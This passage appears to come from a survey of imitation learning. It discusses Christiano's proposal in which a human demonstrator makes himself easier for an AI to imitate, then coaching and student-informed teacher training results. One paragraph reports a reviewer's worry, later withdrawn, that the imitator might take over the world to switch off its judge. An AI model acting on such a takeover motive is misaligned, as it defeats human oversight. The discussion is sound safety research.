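Hugh has to understand Eva well enough to know which of his behaviors reveal that he is the human. In the star example, he might read the rule directly from Eva's weights, but he could not do this with a large neural network. Christiano therefore suggests detailed feedback for learning by trial and error, a model that people can inspect, or training Eva to explain its judgments. Sena and Howard's maze experiment gives some reason to think such help could work, because people taught better after seeing a picture of what the robot had learned. But the picture showed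 where the robot failed, which is easier to understand than the features a network uses to recognize a person.

Even if Hugh knows what gives him away, he may not be able to change it. An AI may move through a game quite differently from a person, and people may find its way of moving difficult. Christiano proposes giving Hugh AI help. Hugh could make the plan and direct an AI-controlled character with instructions such as "move to point X", leaving the small movements to the AI. Software could also search for a path close to Hugh's own that Eva doesn't recognize as human. The copilot that made gear-fitting demonstrations easier to learn from provided this kind of help, although its designers did not train it to fool a judge.

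Christiano also uses AI help to answer the objection that imitation can never exceed human ability. If Hugh works with capable AI assistants, Arthur learns to match Hugh and the assistants together. The next Hugh can then use Arthur as an assistant. Christiano calls it a big open question whether this would make full use of an AI's abilities, and he is less certain that it works here than in his related proposals. Using assistants also weakens the safety argument somewhat, because Arthur then copies their choices as well as Hugh's.

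The most obvious drawback is the human effort required. Christiano replies that only weak learners need many rounds. A strong Eva could work out in advance which rule Hugh and Arthur could not get around, and Hugh would then have to study only that rule. A strong Arthur could predict how Hugh would change his behavior to be easier to imitate, so the players would rarely need to play the game. The method therefore takes the least human effort with the most capable systems, and present-day robots would still need someone to play the rounds.

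The reviewer in *Just Imitate Humans?* thought that meeting halfway might be "the worst of both worlds", or at least no better than imitation. This criticism seems too harsh for the blocks example, where a robot trained by ordinary imitation always fails but one trained by meeting halfway succeeds slowly. The criticism is fairer for tasks where Arthur's main strength is something Hugh can't do even with help, because the game trains Arthur not to use that strength.

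The same reviewer also worried that Arthur would have a reason to take over the world to switch Eva off, but withdrew the objection for current adversarial networks. Eva affects such a network only through adjustments during training, and the network does not model Eva as a machine that somebody could unplug.

Another participant objected to human imitation in general, because a copy accurate enough to be safe might take more data and computing power than a dangerous AI of another kind. The copy has to reproduce human quirks that have nothing to do with the task. Someone replied that an AI that plans has to model the whole world under many possible plans, while an imitator has to model only a few people. Neither side had measurements. Meeting halfway could reduce the data and computing power needed, since Hugh would try to drop any quirk that distinguished him from the AI.

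Neither of Christiano's essays on the proposal reports a trial with people. He points out that researchers already follow a less formal version of it, by choosing tasks that current systems can do and doing them in ways those systems can imitate. In the most similar experiments with people, a headset warned demonstrators when they moved too fast for a robot, and they changed their behavior much as Hugh would. But the warnings came from fixed rules about the robot's body, not from a judge learning to tell the person from the machine.

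### Coaching a learner with easier actions

Researchers have tested the idea more directly by using software as the teacher. A program can calculate how likely a student is to copy each action, which a person can only guess.

He, Daumé and Eisner, in *Imitation Learning by Coaching* (2012), start from the problem that an expert may be too good to imitate, because of either an ability gap or an information gap. They replace the expert with a coach, who demonstrates the action $a$ with the highest value of

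$$\lambda \cdot \text{score}(s, a) - L(s, a)$$

The loss $L(s, a)$ is how bad the action is for the task, and the score is how strongly the learner already favors it. With $\lambda$ at zero, the coach is simply the expert. A higher $\lambda$ makes the coach more willing to accept a worse action that the learner finds easier. This table shows the choice between three actions, with made-up numbers:

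| Action | Loss | Learner's score | Value when λ = 1 | Value when λ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Adequate | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.30 | −0.02 |
| Poor | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.00 | −0.57 |

When $\lambda$ is 1, the coach demonstrates the adequate action. In the experiments, $\lambda$ fell to 37% of its previous value after every round of training, so in this example the coach would switch to the best action in the next round. The rest of the method is DAgger, with the coach in place of the expert.

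He and his colleagues tested this on a task in which a program classifies something, such as a handwritten digit, but is penalized for each piece of information it requests. At each step it chooses which piece to request next or stops and answers. The expert already knew the correct answer, so it could request exactly the piece that pointed to that answer. The learner couldn't copy these choices well, because at the start all the items looked almost the same to it.

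On three datasets, coaching gave a better balance of accuracy and cost than DAgger in almost every setting. It improved gradually, whereas DAgger made one big jump in the second round. The learner still did much worse than the expert. A proof by He and colleagues also limits how far the learner can fall short of the expert. This limit is tighter than DAgger's only to the extent that the learner can fit the coach's actions better than the expert's, so how much coaching helps depends on the task.

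They blame the remaining gap on the learner's simple policy and suggest a more powerful one, but that may not be enough. *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026) studies a similar task and points out that the teacher may choose different actions for items that look identical to the student, as in the hidden-block experiment. This limits how often any student can agree with the teacher, however powerful the student is. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) calls such a teacher "inimitable", because the student can learn only an average of the teacher's actions. To raise the limit, the teacher has to behave differently or the student has to see more.

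### Teachers that train with their students

A common method in robotics has the same problem. Engineers first train a teacher program in a simulation, where it has the exact position of every object, and then train a student that has only a camera to copy it. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, train the two together and have the teacher maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s, a) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi_S(\cdot \mid s)\big) \right]$$

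The first term is the task reward. The second penalizes the difference between what the teacher $\pi_T$ does and what the student $\pi_S$ would do in the same situation, and $\lambda$ sets how much task reward the teacher will give up to be easier to copy. The penalty steers the teacher away from situations where the student would act differently. Training also pulls the teacher's actions directly towards the student's.

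Producing camera images for every step would be slow, so a third network learns to predict the student's actions from the teacher's information. This network does part of Eva's job by showing the teacher which behavior the student can't match.

In the simplest test, a program has to cross a grid with a maze of lava in the middle. The teacher can tell the safe path from the lava, but they look the same to the student. An ordinary teacher goes through the maze, where it earns half a point for each new square of path, and its students fail. With the penalty, the teacher walks around the maze, and the student reaches the goal in every test run by copying it.

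If the teacher is certain of its next step in the maze but the student thinks two steps are equally likely, the divergence is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. In this test $\lambda$ was 1.9, so the teacher loses 1.3 points for the step and gains at most half a point. The teacher therefore gives up the points in the maze and takes a detour that the student can follow.

The other two tests were more realistic. In one, a simulated drone had to fly among four pillars. In the other, a robot arm had to open a drawer, though the arm could block the camera's view of the handle. The table shows how often the students succeeded.

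| Task | Behavioral cloning | DAgger | New network, teacher ignores student | New network, teacher adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly among pillars | 5% | 8% | 38% | 46% |
| Open a drawer | 16% | 34% | 61% | 88% |

Much of the improvement over the older methods came from the new network, in which the teacher and student share the layers that choose the action. The effect of the teacher's adaptation is the difference between the last two columns. For the drone, this was 8 percentage points over three training runs, but the results without adaptation varied by about 11 points from run to run, so the difference could be chance. The drawer result is stronger, though the paper's text reports 77% for the adapting teacher, 47% for DAgger and 27% for cloning, which differ from the figures in its table.

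The teachers learned to behave much as a considerate human demonstrator would, though nobody programmed them to. The adapting drone teacher had no camera, but it learned to fly facing forwards so that the student's camera would show the pillars. The average angle between the camera and the direction of flight fell from 63 to 32 degrees, and the number of pillars in view rose from 2.6 to 3.5. One of the drawer teachers learned to grasp the handle from above, and another lowered part of its arm to keep the handle visible.

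In the drawer task, every teacher succeeded every time, and those that adapted earned more reward than the others. Messikommer and colleagues suggest that the adapting teachers learned a more reliable grasp instead of making several attempts at the handle. Student success ranged from 77% to 95% across the four penalty weights tried and was highest with the smallest weight.

These tests support one part of Christiano's proposal, that a teacher can give up a little efficiency and gain a much better student. They provide little evidence about safety, because the teacher was a reinforcement learning program that maximized a numerical reward, which Christiano hoped to avoid by leaving such choices to a person. The program also practiced for about 98 million steps on the drawer task, while Hugh would have to find an imitable method in far fewer attempts.

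Later work changes what the teacher can observe instead of what it gets rewarded for. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) argues that changing the reward can stop the teacher from learning the task or lead it to exploit the new reward. Its method automatically hides whatever the student can't observe, so the teacher has to find a solution without it. *RAIL* (2026) also restricts the teacher to information that the student can recover from its own observations. Zisselman and colleagues similarly hid the shape of the hole from human operators. Hiding information would not help the robot with the blocks, though, because that robot already sees everything it needs. Its problem is that it is slow, so the teacher has to change its movements.
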